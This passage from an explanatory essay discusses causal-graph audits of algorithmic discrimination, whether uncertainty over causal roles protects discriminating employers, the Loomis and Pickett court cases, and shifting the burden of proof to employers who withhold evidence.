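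The proposal's most important gap is that Zanna and colleagues offer no general rule for deciding which alternative graphs are plausible enough to count. Without one, an auditor can make almost any finding look unresolved by including graphs in which race influences age, as in the COMPAS example. They also have not tested whether auditors or managers would understand the cards or act on them.

### Does uncertainty protect discriminators?

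If auditors report wide ranges and withhold verdicts, an employer who discriminates may benefit, because the employer can point to a graph in which the gap is spurious and say that nobody has proved discrimination. Zanna and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and note that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want a system approved and stress it when they want to delay fixing one.

Current legal practice can make this worry more serious. Binkyte and colleagues' article on discrimination law discusses *Loomis*, an American case in which a defendant challenged the use of a COMPAS score in sentencing but could not examine how the software produced it. The court still allowed judges to consider such scores. In *Pickett*, by contrast, a New Jersey appeal court ruled that the defence could inspect the source code of DNA-matching software under a protective order. Without such access,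 a person who must prove that a protected characteristic changed the outcome can lose simply because they cannot get the evidence.

One reply is that a wide range does not clear the employer either. Zanna and colleagues argue that failing to establish unfairness under one graph does not show that a system is fair, and that the possibility of serious harm can justify precautions before the cause is known. A bank could, for example, suspend a credit model or add human review while it collects better data.

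Uncertainty about roles also gives less protection than the objection suggests. A test for direct discrimination gives the same result whether a column is a mediator or a confounder, provided the auditor holds the column fixed. Many alternative graphs are also easy to rule out, such as any in which race affects date of birth. The protection is greatest where a gap could be either indirect or spurious and the law treats the two differently.

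In those cases, the employer often knows the missing facts, such as when it recorded each column, which criteria it used and which applicants it left out of the table, while the applicant knows none of them. If the employer won't disclose these facts, it seems fair to interpret the range in the applicant's favor. The European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, contained a similar idea. As Binkyte and colleagues explain, a defendant who refused to disclose relevant evidence would have faced a rebuttable presumption of liability. That evidence mainly concerned compliance with the AI Act, so it was narrower than what a causal audit needs.
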